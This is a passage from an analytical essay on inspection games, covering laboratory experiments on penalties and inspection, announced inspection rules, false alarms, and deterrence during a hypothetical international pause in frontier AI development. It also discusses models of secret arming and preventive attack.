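The bargain is also hard to enforce. In the running example, a complying state loses only 0.03 per situation in equilibrium, compared with nothing if the inspector ignores all alarms. If the only threat is a return to the equilibrium, a state that cheats once gains 2, and it would take about 70 situations of losing 0.03 to cancel that gain. The inspector also has to detect the cheating, which is the original problem.

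Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2016), in *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game*, tested repetition directly, with 178 participants at the University of Nottingham. Each pair stayed together for at least 70 rounds. One member, the employer, chose whether to inspect while the other, the employee, chose whether to work or shirk. The payoffs in points were:

| | Employee works | Employee shirks |
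|---|---|---|
| Employer inspects | employer 30, employee 20 | employer 10, employee 15 |
| Employer does not inspect | employer 45, employee 20 | employer 5, employee 35 |

In the single-round equilibrium, employers inspect 75% of the time and employees shirk 75% of the time. As in the running example, returning to this equilibrium is a weak threat, because an employee earns 20 on average either way. The best the pair can do using this threat is to let the employee occasionally shirk without being inspected.

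The 17 pairs who played this basic game mostly failed to reach any such understanding. Employers inspected in 70% of rounds overall, and at about the equilibrium rate in the last third of the session. Employees shirked in 46% of rounds, which was far less than predicted, but an understanding could have left almost no shirking.

Further pairs played a version in which the employer, after inspecting, could pay to punish the employee. Each point spent took three from the employee. A selfish employer would never pay to punish in a single round, so on Tsebelis's reasoning the option should change nothing. Shirking fell to 29%, and employers inspected 56% of the time. This supports Bianco, since the bargain had lacked a credible threat of something worse than the equilibrium. Rewards that employers could give without inspecting first worked even better, reducing shirking to 15% and inspections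 to 32%. These employers had an advantage over a treaty inspector, however, because they learned after each round what the employee had done, even if they had not inspected.

### Who moves first, and how finely

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, gave two other reasons why incentives should matter. One is that the policy-maker may move first. The offender then faces a fixed policy and responds to the penalty much as Becker thought. Suppose the inspector in the running example is committed to answering 60% of alarms. With a penalty of 4, the state expects to lose 0.16 by cheating and only 0.03 by complying, so it complies. With a penalty of 3, it expects to gain 0.2 by cheating, so it cheats.

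Their other reason applies even when neither side moves first. They show that changing penalties leaves the crime rate the same only if the available policies are discrete and payoffs change only slightly. The running example illustrates both conditions. If the penalty for cheating fell from 4 to 1.2, answering every alarm would no longer deter the state, and the violation probability would again jump to 20.9%.

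The requirement of discrete policies matters more, because real evidence usually comes in degrees. With the original penalty, the inspector with a single noisy measurement sets a threshold of 2.43 standard deviations, and the state cheats 0.64% of the time. Doubling the penalty lets the inspector respond to fewer violations, 20% instead of 33%, so it raises its threshold to 2.84. A reading at the higher threshold is stronger evidence of cheating, so the inspector is indifferent between responding and not responding to it only if cheating is rarer, and the equilibrium probability of a violation falls to 0.28%. With graded evidence, a harsher penalty therefore reduces both responses and cheating, even when both sides are perfectly rational.

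In *Penalty and Crime*, Tsebelis (1993) replied with two more models, one in which each side is unsure about the other and one with more than two strategies. In both, he again found that penalties affect only the police's behaviour. Weissing and Ostrom (1991) had already concluded that this result holds in some cases but not others, although they thought his criticism of decision theory still held. The calculation above supports both conclusions. An analyst should treat a potential violator as a strategic opponent rather than a random event, but whether penalties change the violator's behaviour depends on the details of the game.

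### Behaviour that circles the equilibrium

The equilibrium also assumes that each side has worked out what the other will do. Evolutionary models drop this assumption and let behaviour adjust through experience. Kolokoltsov and colleagues model a large population whose members copy others who seem to be doing better. Violators do better than compliers when the level of inspection is below its ordinary equilibrium value, l/(λ(l + f)), so violations spread below that level and decline above it.

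If the inspector is also learning from experience, inspections and violations can rise and fall in response to each other, as checks and dodging did in the ticket game. Rauhut and Junker simulated 1,000 potential thieves and 1,000 inspectors who each expected their opponents to keep acting as they had on average so far. Over 1,000 rounds, the rates of theft and inspection swung widely around the equilibrium, although their long-run averages matched it. Adding random errors to the players' decisions made the swings smaller.

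An inspector in such a cycle could not rely on the equilibrium rate in any particular year. Recent experience would also mislead it, because it has most reason to relax when violations are rarest. But these models suit tax or transport better than arms control, where there are few great powers to copy and few past violations to learn from.

### Thieves and inspectors in Leipzig

Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, tested the prediction about penalties in a laboratory experiment with 196 participants, half of them potential thieves and half inspectors. They were students from various fields at the University of Leipzig, according to the slides in Rauhut (2006), *Crime and Punishment*. The potential thieves first earned money in a knowledge quiz. In each of 30 rounds, the computer paired the potential thieves at random and gave each one an inspector. A thief gained 5 points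 and the victim lost 10. Inspecting cost 5 points and brought a reward of 10 if it exposed a theft. The penalty for a detected theft was 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the other half. About half the participants had the low penalty first.

The reward for inspectors did not depend on the penalty, so the experiment avoids the complication of the ticket game. An inspector breaks even when half of the potential thieves steal, whatever the penalty. A thief breaks even when the inspection rate is 5/6, or 83%, under the low penalty and 5/25, or 20%, under the high one. Rauhut and Junker report what happened. The observed ranges below cover the middle half of the rounds:

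| | Low penalty | High penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Theft, predicted | 50% | 50% |
| Theft, low penalty first | 54–66% | 33–46% |
| Theft, high penalty first | 64–72% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, predicted | 83% | 20% |
| Inspection, low penalty first | 48–56% | 31–40% |
| Inspection, high penalty first | 54–64% | 42–56% |

Theft and inspection both fell when the penalty rose. In Rauhut's regression, the higher penalty reduced theft by 21 percentage points, although the equilibrium predicts no change. It reduced inspection by 15 points, while the equilibrium predicts a fall of 63. Tsebelis was right that heavier penalties make inspectors less active, but the effect was about a quarter of the predicted size, and thieves also responded to their own incentives.

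Theft fell partly because participants responded sensibly to inspectors who adjusted too little to the change in penalty. Under the low penalty, inspectors inspected too little, and at an inspection rate of 55%, for example, a thief gained 1.7 points on average. Under the high penalty, they inspected too much, and at a rate of 40% a thief lost 5 points on average. These incentives don't fully explain the behaviour, since many participants still stole when they could expect to lose points.

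The inspectors also had little reason to think hard. Their points were worth 2 cents each, compared with 10 cents for the potential thieves, so a wasted inspection cost an inspector 10 cents.

Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, ran a version of this test with 200 participants that changed the inspectors' rewards instead of the thieves' penalties. In equilibrium, a larger reward should reduce theft and leave inspection unchanged. Theft did fall, but inspectors also inspected more. In both experiments, people responded to the other side's incentives, as game theory predicts, but also to their own, as intuition predicts.

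*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) tests the equilibrium prediction that fines for violators reduce violations while bonuses for compliant people increase them. The prediction about bonuses follows if the inspecting authority pays them, because inspecting then becomes more expensive and more people have to violate before it is worthwhile. Fines did reduce violations. In an earlier version of the study, *Inducing Good Behavior* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2010), fines reduced shirking more than bonuses did, but contrary to the prediction, bonuses did not increase it.

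People may also have motives that none of these models include. In *An experimental test of the deterrence hypothesis*, participants could steal from one another under deterrents of varying strength. Participants stole more as deterrence increased, except when the deterrents were very strong. The selfish ones stole less, as expected, but those who otherwise cared about fairness stole more.

### When mistakes are cheap

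*Quantal response* models explain much of this pattern by assuming that people make mistakes, and make them less often when they cost more. Each player also takes the other's mistakes into account. In a common version, the probability of cheating is

1/(1 + e^(−k × gain from cheating))

where the gain is relative to complying and k measures how sensitive the player is to payoffs. If k is zero, the player might as well toss a coin. If k is very large, the player almost always chooses the better option, and the model approaches the ordinary equilibrium.

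In that equilibrium neither side loses anything by making a mistake, because each is indifferent between its options. In a quantal response model, a heavier penalty still directly discourages the state from cheating, because it makes cheating a worse mistake. Applied to both sides of the Leipzig game, with k set at 0.2 per point to suit the data, the formula predicts that theft falls from 59% to 28% and inspection from 54% to 39%. Both changes are in the right direction and the fall in inspection is about the right size, but the predicted fall in theft is too large.

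Nosenzo and colleagues found in their 2010 version that quantal response explained the departures from equilibrium well, as did a rival theory in which players drift towards whatever would have earned them more. The 2016 results are harder to explain. At the average rates in the basic game, an employee earned 20 points by working and would have earned 21 by shirking, so working too often lost employees little. But employers earned about 21 points when they inspected and would have earned about 27 by not inspecting. These averages may hide pairs in which heavy shirking justified heavy inspection, but errors that lose few points do not obviously explain so much inspecting.

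Rauhut and Junker used a different kind of error. They compared simulations in which players misjudged how often their opponents stole or inspected with simulations in which the whole decision was partly random. The partly random simulations matched the data when chance and calculation had about equal weight. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters people because people's rationality is limited. This is too strong as a general claim, because the graded measurement above gives a deterrent effect even when players make no mistakes. They also acknowledge that their results depend on the kind of randomness they chose.

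Mistakes matter most where the equilibrium rate of cheating is close to zero, because they can raise it much more than they can lower it. Suppose that k is 2 for both sides in the running example, so that a player choosing between two options whose payoffs differ by 1 picks the worse one about 12% of the time. Suppose also that the inspector never responds without an alarm. The state then cheats 4.5% of the time instead of 0.92%, and the inspector answers 99% of alarms. If the penalty doubles to 8, cheating falls to 1.4% and the inspector answers 70% of alarms. Nobody knows what k would be for a government, so 4.5% is no better an estimate than 0.92%, but it shows how much a modest error rate could change the prior.

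### From students to a government

Rauhut found that the students in his Leipzig experiment learned slowly, even though they made 30 decisions for small sums and saw the result after each one. A government considering a secret training run might decide only once, with far more at stake and a staff to study the problem. Its behavior could be closer to the equilibrium than the students' because it can reason carefully, or further away because it has no earlier rounds from which to learn how the inspector behaves.

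In these inspection games, inspecting also revealed the truth, so nobody had to interpret an alarm. *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt* (Baumann and Friehe, 2015) came closer to the treaty inspector's problem because third parties had to decide whether to punish on uncertain evidence. Better evidence made punishment more likely, but neither the harm done nor the size of the sanction affected it. An inspector who behaved this way would not lower its action threshold for a more dangerous violation, even though the cost calculation requires a lower one. Potential violators responded strongly to the probability of punishment they expected but did not respond to its severity. Tsebelis also predicts that severity has no effect on violators, but his mechanism cannot explain this result, because the punishers did not become more lenient as the sanction grew.

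Another difficulty is that the predicted cheating rate in most of these experiments is a half or three quarters, which makes changes easy to detect. At a rate of 0.92%, the 1,470 decisions that potential thieves made under each penalty in the Leipzig experiment would have included about 14 thefts. If a penalty had cut cheating by a third, the change would probably have gone unnoticed.

Theft rates in laboratory experiments are also averages over a population. Rauhut and Junker found that some participants stole much more readily than others and that these differences persisted. A theft rate of 50% could come from a hundred people who each steal half the time, or from fifty who always steal and fifty who never do. An inspector who faces a single state has to ask whether that state always cheats, never cheats or cheats some of the time.

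## Announced rules and deterrence

An inspector that could commit to a rule before the state chose whether to cheat could reduce the rate of cheating in the running example to zero. In this arrangement, which game theorists call *inspector leadership*, the inspector makes a binding announcement of how it will treat alarms, and the state then decides what to do, knowing the rule. Maschler (1966) analyzed such a game in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*. He assumed that only the inspector can make such an announcement, because the state has already promised to comply and so cannot openly threaten to break its promise.

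Without commitment, the inspector answers 56% of alarms, the state cheats 0.92% of the time, and the inspector loses 0.101 per situation on average. If the inspector instead promises to answer 57% of alarms, a state that cheats expects to lose 0.05 (3.6 × 0.57 − 2), and one that complies expects to lose 0.03 (0.05 × 0.57). The state therefore complies every time, and the inspector loses only what it spends on false alarms. That loss falls toward 0.028 as the promised share falls toward 56.3%, where the state would lose equally from cheating and complying.

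| | Alarms answered | State cheats | Inspector's expected loss | State's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 56% | 0.92% | 0.101 | 0.028 |
| Smallest promise that deters | just over 56% | never | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Promise to answer every alarm | 100% | never | 0.050 | 0.050 |

The inspector behaves almost exactly as it did before. It gains because 0.073 of its original loss came from the rare violations, which now stop. Von Stengel shows that, in games of this type generally, the leader commits to the probability it would use anyway, the follower complies, and only the leader is better off. At exactly 56.3% the state is indifferent and could still cheat. But the inspector could then make compliance strictly better by raising the share a tiny amount, so compliance is the only stable reply.

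A cautious inspector would promise to answer more alarms than the minimum needed for deterrence, because a margin of safety adds little to its expected loss. If the state wrongly believed that the detection probability was 50% instead of 60%, the inspector would have to answer 68% of alarms to deter it. Promising to answer all of them would deter any state that put the detection probability above 34%, and would raise the inspector's expected loss by only 0.022. Some states have so much to gain from cheating that no announcement deters them.

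An inspector with a quota of visits has the further problem that it cannot deter violations once the quota is used up. In Dresher's smallest game, with one inspection and two periods, the inspector can announce that it will come in the first period with probability 1/3. The opponent then complies as long as the inspection remains unused, but if the inspector comes in the first period, the opponent violates safely in the second. Suppose the inspector loses 1 from an undetected violation and 1/2 from one it catches. By von Stengel's formulas, committing to this announcement then reduces the inspector's expected loss from 2/3 to 1/3.

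### Announcing a false-alarm rate

Avenhaus describes a form of leadership closer to what a treaty could specify. The inspector always verifies, and it announces the false-alarm rate of its test. The announced rate tells the state how strong the evidence must be to raise an alarm, because requiring weaker evidence produces more false alarms and catches more violations. The state complies if the announced rate is above a critical value and cheats if it is below.

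With the payoffs of the running example, the critical rate satisfies

false-alarm rate × 1 = detection probability × 4 − (1 − detection probability) × 2

The left side is what a complying state expects to lose, and the right side is what a cheating state expects to lose on balance. For the single noisy measurement introduced earlier, the solution is a false-alarm rate of 0.76% and a detection probability of 33%. The alarm threshold is 2.43 standard deviations, the same as without commitment, but the inspector's expected loss falls from 0.058 to 0.008 because the state no longer cheats.

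Avenhaus finds that the inspector does best exactly at the critical rate, but at a slightly lower rate the state cheats, and the inspector's expected loss jumps from 0.008 to about 8. At a higher rate, the inspector loses only slightly more, from false alarms. Doubling the rate to 1.5% would add about 0.007 to the loss and would still deter a state whose gain from undetected cheating was 3 instead of 2. An inspector who is at all unsure of the state's gain should choose the higher rate.

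The state also learns from an announcement what it has to evade. Avenhaus and Okada (1992) report in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* that various international safeguards systems use the leadership principle. In their game, a state that decides to divert material plans the diversion around the announced test, so the critical rate has to be based on the detection probability that remains.

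Their model also covers inspection over time. They show that when early detection matters, the inspector can choose its procedure by comparing how long the test runs on average before an alarm when the state complies and when it cheats. Early detection matters for hidden training runs because an alarm that comes after the run has finished cannot stop it.

### If nobody cheats, every alarm is false

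If an announced rule deters all cheating, every alarm is false, so an inspector who updates on the evidence would not act on one. A state that foresees this has no reason to believe the announcement, and the two return to the equilibrium in which the probability of cheating is 0.92%. The same reasoning ruled out full compliance without commitment.

The leadership models avoid this difficulty by assumption. Avenhaus and Okada require an equilibrium that excludes threats nobody would carry out, but in their game the inspector moves only once, before the state does, and the announced test then runs automatically. The requirement therefore rules out empty threats by the state but does not address whether the inspector would still want to respond after an alarm.

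Criminal courts face the same problem if jurors reason as Bayesians. In *Bayesian Juries and The Limits to Deterrence*, Friedman and Wickelgren (2006) model jurors with imperfect evidence. When crime is very rare, a defendant is probably innocent even if the evidence is incriminating, so the jury acquits. The crime rate therefore has a minimum above zero, which no increase in the penalty can lower. The 0.92% in the running example is a minimum of this kind.

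Friedman and Wickelgren find that better evidence and a higher threshold for prosecution both lower the floor. An arms agreement could apply the second remedy by having a technical body check each alarm before passing it to the inspector. Suppose five in six genuine alarms pass this check but only one in five false alarms do. The alarms that reach the inspector are then 50 times as probable under violation as under compliance, up from 12 times, and the equilibrium violation probability falls from 0.92% to 0.22%. If the check is so strict that the detection probability falls below about a third, inspection no longer deters the state at all.

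The floor also depends on a limit to how strong the evidence can be. With the single noisy measurement, ever heavier penalties would push cheating towards zero, because the inspector would respond only to extreme readings that almost never occur under compliance. Real instruments probably have such a limit, because a commercial data centre that its owner forgot to register could produce the same power readings as a forbidden one, however high they were.

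### Evidence that deters and evidence that convinces

The conflict arises because the inspector uses the same evidence both to deter cheating and to judge whether it has occurred. Kaplow (2012) argues in *Burden of Proof* that courts have confused these purposes. American civil courts hold a defendant liable if liability is more likely than not, which is a rule about the posterior probability. Kaplow instead asks how strong courts should require the evidence to be in order to do the most good, given that people know the rule and adapt to it.

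Lowering the evidence threshold slightly discourages some harmful acts, but it also chills some lawful ones, because innocent people become more likely to face a penalty. The benefit depends on how much the expected penalty for harmful acts rises, how many potential offenders are close to changing their minds, and how much society gains from each act prevented. The harm depends on the corresponding quantities for lawful acts. The probability that a particular defendant is guilty depends instead on how many harmful and lawful acts come before the court and how often each kind produces evidence like that against the defendant. Kaplow concludes that the best threshold could correspond to any posterior probability of guilt.

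Judging legal systems by the accuracy of their findings can favour the worse system. In the extreme case, if the law deters every harmful act but courts occasionally make mistakes, every finding of liability is wrong, whereas if everybody offends, every finding is right even when courts choose whom to punish at random. Similarly, in the running example, an inspector who answers every alarm will find that none is genuine, because the state never cheats, while one who ignores them all could be sure that every violation alarm was real, because the state would always be cheating.

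Kaplow also shows that requiring stronger evidence can make the cases that barely meet the requirement less likely to be violations. Suppose that under a low threshold most data-centre operators avoid a lawful workload that looks suspicious, so inspectors examine 20 violations and 20 lawful cases. Evidence exactly at the threshold appears in 10% of the violations and 5% of the lawful cases, or two violations and one lawful case. The inspectors then raise the threshold to a level of evidence that appears in 8% of violations and 2% of lawful cases. If violations rise to 25 and 200 operators now run the lawful workload, two violations and four lawful cases fall exactly at the new threshold. The probability that a case at the threshold is a violation has fallen from two thirds to one third, even though the evidence is twice as strong.

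For decisions about the future, Kaplow accepts something closer to the ordinary use of the posterior. A doctor deciding whether to operate should weigh the probability of disease against the benefits and harms of surgery, because the doctor's rule did not influence whether the patient became ill. The inspector's 10% action threshold comes from the same kind of calculation. It suits a training run still in progress, which a response can stop. Once the run has finished and the developer has copied the model, a response may recover little or nothing. An inspector who had not committed to responding would then have no reason to do so, even with certain proof, so only a binding rule could deter the violation.

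### What could bind a government

A treaty could define an alarm and prescribe the response. Many clauses would only give the inspector a right to respond, which would not solve the problem because the inspector could decline to use it. A duty to respond would be stronger. In the running example, any political or legal penalty above 1 for ignoring an alarm would make the inspector respond even if it was sure the alarm was false. But somebody has to enforce the duty, and the inspected state is unlikely to complain that its inspector was too lenient. In an agreement between two powers, there may be nobody else to enforce it.

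The parties could also take the decision away from anyone inclined to recalculate the posterior. Siegel and Strulovici (2021), in *Judicial Mechanism Design*, suggest that criminal courts may achieve something like this by separating the people who establish the facts from those who set the sentence. In an arms agreement, a technical secretariat might certify that a reading had crossed the agreed threshold, which would trigger an automatic response. If the rule required a response to only a share of alarms, the parties could select them with what von Stengel calls a roulette wheel, a device whose probabilities the other side can verify. If the evidence came in degrees, a published threshold would be enough without the device.

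Automatic responses are easier to accept when they are mild for a state that has complied. If the first response to an alarm were a site visit that stopped a real violation just as well, but gave the inspector a loss of 0.1 instead of 1 when it found nothing, the equilibrium violation probability would fall from 0.92% to 0.09% even without commitment, and the inspector's expected loss would fall from 0.101 to 0.010. A reliable way to follow up alarms with little loss to the inspector would therefore provide much of the benefit of a binding promise. It is doubtful that one exists for AI, because a visit has to find the right building and a violator has a strong incentive to delay it.

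Reputation is the remaining reason an inspector might keep the promise. An inspector who ignores a false alarm avoids a loss of 1. If the state then stopped believing the promise, the two would return to the equilibrium without commitment, where the inspector loses 0.073 more per situation. These added losses would exceed the initial gain after about 14 situations. With one situation a year, a government that discounted the future by more than about 7% annually would break its promise.

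Even a patient government would have trouble building this reputation. While the state complies, an alarm occurs in only one situation out of twenty, so the inspector would have a chance to show its resolve about once in 20 years. The state would also have to know that an alarm had occurred. If only the inspector's intelligence service saw the signal, ignoring it would not harm the inspector's reputation. Publishing alarms would solve this but would also show the state what the inspector can detect. A promise to answer every alarm would be much easier to check than a promise to answer 57% of them, because the state could not attribute an unanswered alarm to chance.

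### Deterrence during an AI pause

The credibility problem does not arise in *Agreements Have a Clock*, because monitoring in its model never produces a false alarm. Two countries have agreed to pause frontier AI development. They agree on the amount of monitoring and pay for it up front, and each then decides whether to keep the pause or advance in secret. Monitoring can miss a secret advance or detect it too late. If the advance is detected within the *response window*, the other country can restart its own programme and the two race. The window in the main example is 12 months, the time a country six months behind would need to catch up with a leader that had stopped.

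The payoffs are illustrative and the same for both countries. Each gets 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1.0 if they race. A country that advances without a timely answer gets 3.2, and the one that waits gets 0.6. Let p be the probability of a timely finding. A country that cheats can then expect

1.0p + 3.2(1 − p) = 3.2 − 2.2p

Keeping the pause is at least as good when this is at most 2.5, so p must be at least 0.7/2.2, or 32%. If findings arrive at random at an average rate of m per month, the probability of at least one within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For this probability to reach 32% in a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.032, or an average of one finding every 31 months.

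Deterrence can therefore work even when detection is weak. A country that tried to cheat would succeed 68% of the time, but the 32% risk of a race offsets the gain, so it has no incentive to try. This holds only if governments calculate as the model assumes. A government that misjudged the odds, or valued supremacy at more than 3.2, might try to cheat and would probably succeed.

More monitoring would lower the chance that an attempt succeeds, but the countries would accept only a limited amount. Lowering that chance to 10% would take about six times the monitoring needed for deterrence. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, and monitoring is assumed to reduce that gain by 27 for each finding per month, so neither would agree to more than 0.056 findings per month. Even at that limit, an attempt at the start of the pause would succeed 51% of the time.

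With these payoffs, the threat to restart is credible. A country that has received a true finding gets 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by continuing to wait, and it has already paid for the monitoring. The threat would be less credible if findings could be false. Restarting over a false finding would lose the country 1.5, by turning a pause worth 2.5 into a race worth 1.0, while restarting over a true one gains only 0.4. The country would therefore have to be at least 79% sure of a violation before restarting (1.5/1.9), compared with 10% for the inspector in the running example. If alarms were as strong as in that example, the country would ignore them unless its prior probability of a violation was above 24%.

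The threat to restart can fail even when the findings are true, if the race is dangerous enough. In the model's separate simulation of AI development, the probability of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race from the start, compared with 2.3% for a 36-month pause. At those risks, a leader that discovered cheating would prefer to keep waiting, so no amount of monitoring could deter the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. At the assumed price of monitoring, the agreement would then hold only until month 10.4. The model allows no response other than restarting, so it excludes sabotage and preventive attack.

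Under the original payoffs, the agreement holds from the start, but deterring cheating gets harder over time. Computing power keeps growing while the two countries' AI capabilities stay fixed, so the later the follower cheats, the faster it catches up.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Value of cooperating after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
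| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Cooperation has to be worth more than racing, which yields 1.0, and after month 18.9 it no longer is. If a government took two months to act on a finding, that limit would drop to month 10.9, which is an argument for deciding on the response in advance. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to at least month 31.8, and doubling it would rule out any agreement.

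Cooperation is possible under these conditions, but mutual racing remains an equilibrium even after both countries have joined and paid for monitoring. A country that expects its rival to advance gets 1.0 by advancing too and 0.6 by pausing alone, so mutual suspicion would be enough to end the agreement.

### False sanctions and the decision to join

In Maschler's model, the inspected party cannot openly threaten to cheat, but a state can refuse to join an agreement or threaten to leave it. A binding rule makes both more likely, because it commits the inspector to punishing states it believes are innocent.

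False sanctions also weaken deterrence directly, by making compliance less attractive. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) note in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* that, under the standard economic theory, convicting an innocent person harms deterrence as much as acquitting a guilty one. In the running example, a false response does only a sixth as much harm as a failure to respond to cheating, because a false response leaves a complying state 1 worse off, while a response to real cheating leaves the state 6 worse off than if it had escaped. An automatic sanction would narrow this difference, since it would fall equally on the innocent and the guilty.

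Suppose every alarm triggers a sanction that reduces the state's payoff by F, whether or not the state has cheated. A complying state expects to lose 0.05F, and a cheating state expects to gain 0.4 × 2 − 0.6F. The sanction deters cheating if F is more than 1.45. But if membership of the agreement is worth 0.1 to the state in each situation, it will join only if F is less than 2. If membership is worth 0.05, F must be less than 1, so no sanction is both large enough to deter cheating and small enough for the state to join.

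A better detector relaxes both limits. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and a detection probability of 90%, any sanction above 0.22 deters cheating, and a state that values membership at 0.05 will accept a sanction of up to 5. Heavier sanctions can't relax both limits, because they discourage joining as well as cheating. An inspector who wanted a pretext would make this problem worse. Kaplow mentions that demanding strong evidence can make it harder for police and prosecutors to abuse their powers against political opponents, and a state that distrusted its inspector would have the same reason to insist on a high threshold.

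The AI pause would also be sensitive to false findings. Suppose false findings restarted the race 16% of the time when both countries had complied. The average value of keeping the pause would then fall from 2.5 to 2.26, and the probability of a timely finding needed to deter cheating would rise from 32% to 43%. Each country's monitoring cost would rise from 0.86 to 1.25. The net value at the start of the pause would then be about 1.01, so the two countries would gain almost nothing by signing.

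## Models of secret arming and preventive attack

Where no agreement exists, or a state refuses inspection, a government that suspects a rival of secretly building a dangerous weapon can rely only on its own intelligence. It may decide to attack before the weapon is ready. Scholars of international relations model this choice as a game much like the inspection game, with the suspected state in place of the inspected state and the suspicious government in place of the inspector. The stakes are higher, because the government may start a war with a state that was not building a weapon.

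### Why states keep each other guessing

Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, show that states can become uncertain about each other's forces even if neither has any secrets at the start. In their models, two states invest in military capacity and then bargain. If the bargaining fails, they go to war, and what each gets from the war depends on both investments. In a large class of such models, states have an incentive to keep each other guessing about their exact capacity, even though this creates a risk of war.

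In a simplified version with invented figures, two states are dividing a prize worth 10. Only the first state can arm, and arming reduces its payoff by 1. The second state offers the first a share without seeing whether it has armed, and the first either accepts or goes to war. War is worth 5 to the first state if it has armed and 2 if it hasn't. For the second state, war is worth 3 if the first has armed and 6 if it hasn't.

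The second state will offer either 5, which the first accepts whether or not it has armed, or 2, which it accepts only if unarmed. If the second state were sure that the first had armed, it would offer 5, and the first could have saved the cost of arming. If the second state were sure that the first had not armed, it would offer 2, and the first would do better to arm and fight, for a net gain of 4. Either belief would give the first state a reason to prove it wrong, so both states have to be unpredictable.

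An offer of 5 leaves the second state with 5. An offer of 2 leaves it with 8 if the first state is unarmed and 3 if it is armed, which averages 5 when the first state arms 60% of the time. At that rate the second state is indifferent between the two offers. The first state is indifferent between arming and not arming when the second makes the high offer two thirds of the time. War follows whenever an armed state receives the low offer, which happens in 20% of cases. As in the inspection equilibrium, the probability of arming depends on the payoffs of the side that cannot see it. If arming were visible, the first state would always arm, the second would offer 5, and they would never fight.

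Meirowitz and Sartori use their result to explain why states spend so much on military secrecy and so often disagree about who is stronger. For an inspector, the result means that a rival's secrecy about computing power is weak evidence of a forbidden training run, because states have reasons to hide their capacity whether it is large or small.

### Attacks without evidence

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, consider a state that can make a military investment large enough to shift the balance of power, and a rival that can attack before the shift takes effect. The state first decides whether to invest, then the rival sees any evidence of the investment and decides whether to attack. If the investment is perfectly visible, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace prevails. If the state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to complete the shift before its rival can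 respond, and the rival, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence.

The running example's payoffs show why the size of the shift matters. Suppose there are no false alarms and the rival detects a hidden programme 60% of the time. A state that gains 2 from success and loses 4 if the rival responds will not arm, as long as the rival acts on what it detects. If success would give the state a decisive advantage worth 12, it would expect to gain 2.4 by arming (0.4 × 12 − 0.6 × 4), even though the rival would probably catch it.

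To remove that gain, the rival would have to attack 44% of the time when it had found nothing. It is willing to do this only if the probability of a hidden programme is still 10% after a search finds nothing, which requires the state to arm in 22% of cases. Nine in ten attacks made without evidence would then hit a state that had not armed.

The rival would lose far more in a real war than the 1 that the example assigns to a needless response. If it lost 9 from a needless attack, it would want to be 50% sure that the state was arming before it attacked, and the equilibrium probability of secret arming would rise from 22% to 71%. The rate of attacks without evidence would stay at 44%, because it depends on the state's payoffs. In equilibrium, a rival more reluctant to attack by mistake therefore faces more secret arming but attacks just as often without evidence.

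### How the quality of intelligence changes both sides

Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder*, add a way for the state to prove its innocence. The state first decides in secret whether to build a bomb. If it does not build one, it can open its facilities to inspectors, which ends the game. If the facilities stay closed, the rival gets an intelligence report of either "bomb" or "no bomb" and decides whether to attack. Both sides know how often the reports are correct. Only the state knows how much it would lose by opening up, for example by looking weak to its own population or to other enemies.

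The payoffs in their numerical example are:

| | Rival does not attack | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| State builds | state 1, rival 0 | state 0, rival 0.7 |
| State does not build and stays closed | state 0.15, rival 1 | state 0.10, rival 0.2 |

A state that opens its facilities gets a payoff of 0.15 minus what it loses by opening them. In 10% of cases that loss is 0.015, and the state would rather open than face a certain attack. In the other 90% the loss is above 0.1, and the state would rather face the attack. Attacking raises the rival's payoff by 0.7 if there is a bomb and lowers it by 0.8 if there is none, so the rival gains by attacking only if the probability of a bomb is above its action threshold of 0.8/1.5, or 53%.

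If the reports are correct 80% of the time, as in the paper, and the rival attacks after every "bomb" report and at no other time, a state that builds escapes attack 20% of the time and expects a payoff of 0.20. A closed state that does not build expects only 0.14, so this policy fails to deter building, and the rival must sometimes attack after a "no bomb" report as well. It will do so only if the probability that a closed state has a bomb is still 53% after such a report. A "no bomb" report is four times as likely when the state has no bomb as when it has one, so the prior odds of a bomb must be four times the threshold odds, or 32 to 7. At those odds, 82% of closed states build.

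At an accuracy of 90%, attacking after every "bomb" report would be enough. A builder would expect only 0.10, less than the 0.145 it could get by not building. The "bomb" report now has to be the one that leaves the rival undecided, and it is nine times as probable when it is true, so the odds of building fall to a ninth of the threshold odds. The formulas of Jelnov and colleagues give these results at other levels of accuracy:

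| Accuracy of reports | Probability that the state builds | Attacks after "bomb" | Attacks after "no bomb" | Attacks on closed states without a bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (worthless) | 48% | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| 70% | 65% | 100% | 62% | 74% |
| 80% | 74% | 100% | 38% | 50% |
| 90% | 11% | 95% | 0% | 9% |
| 95% | 6% | 90% | 0% | 4% |

Moderately good intelligence makes building more common than no intelligence. A rival with more accurate reports attacks less often after a report of "no bomb", so a builder is more likely to escape attack. This continues until accuracy passes 86%, where the probability of building drops from 87% to 16%. (The paper prints this limit as 82%, but its formula gives 86% with these payoffs.) The running example has a similar jump, between 0.92% and 20.9%, at the point where answering every alarm is no longer enough to deter the state.

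Better intelligence always benefits the rival, because its attacks become more accurate even though the state builds more often. More surprisingly, it also benefits the state, which faces fewer attacks as the rival's information improves. Jelnov and colleagues suggest that the state could even gain by leaking information to the rival.

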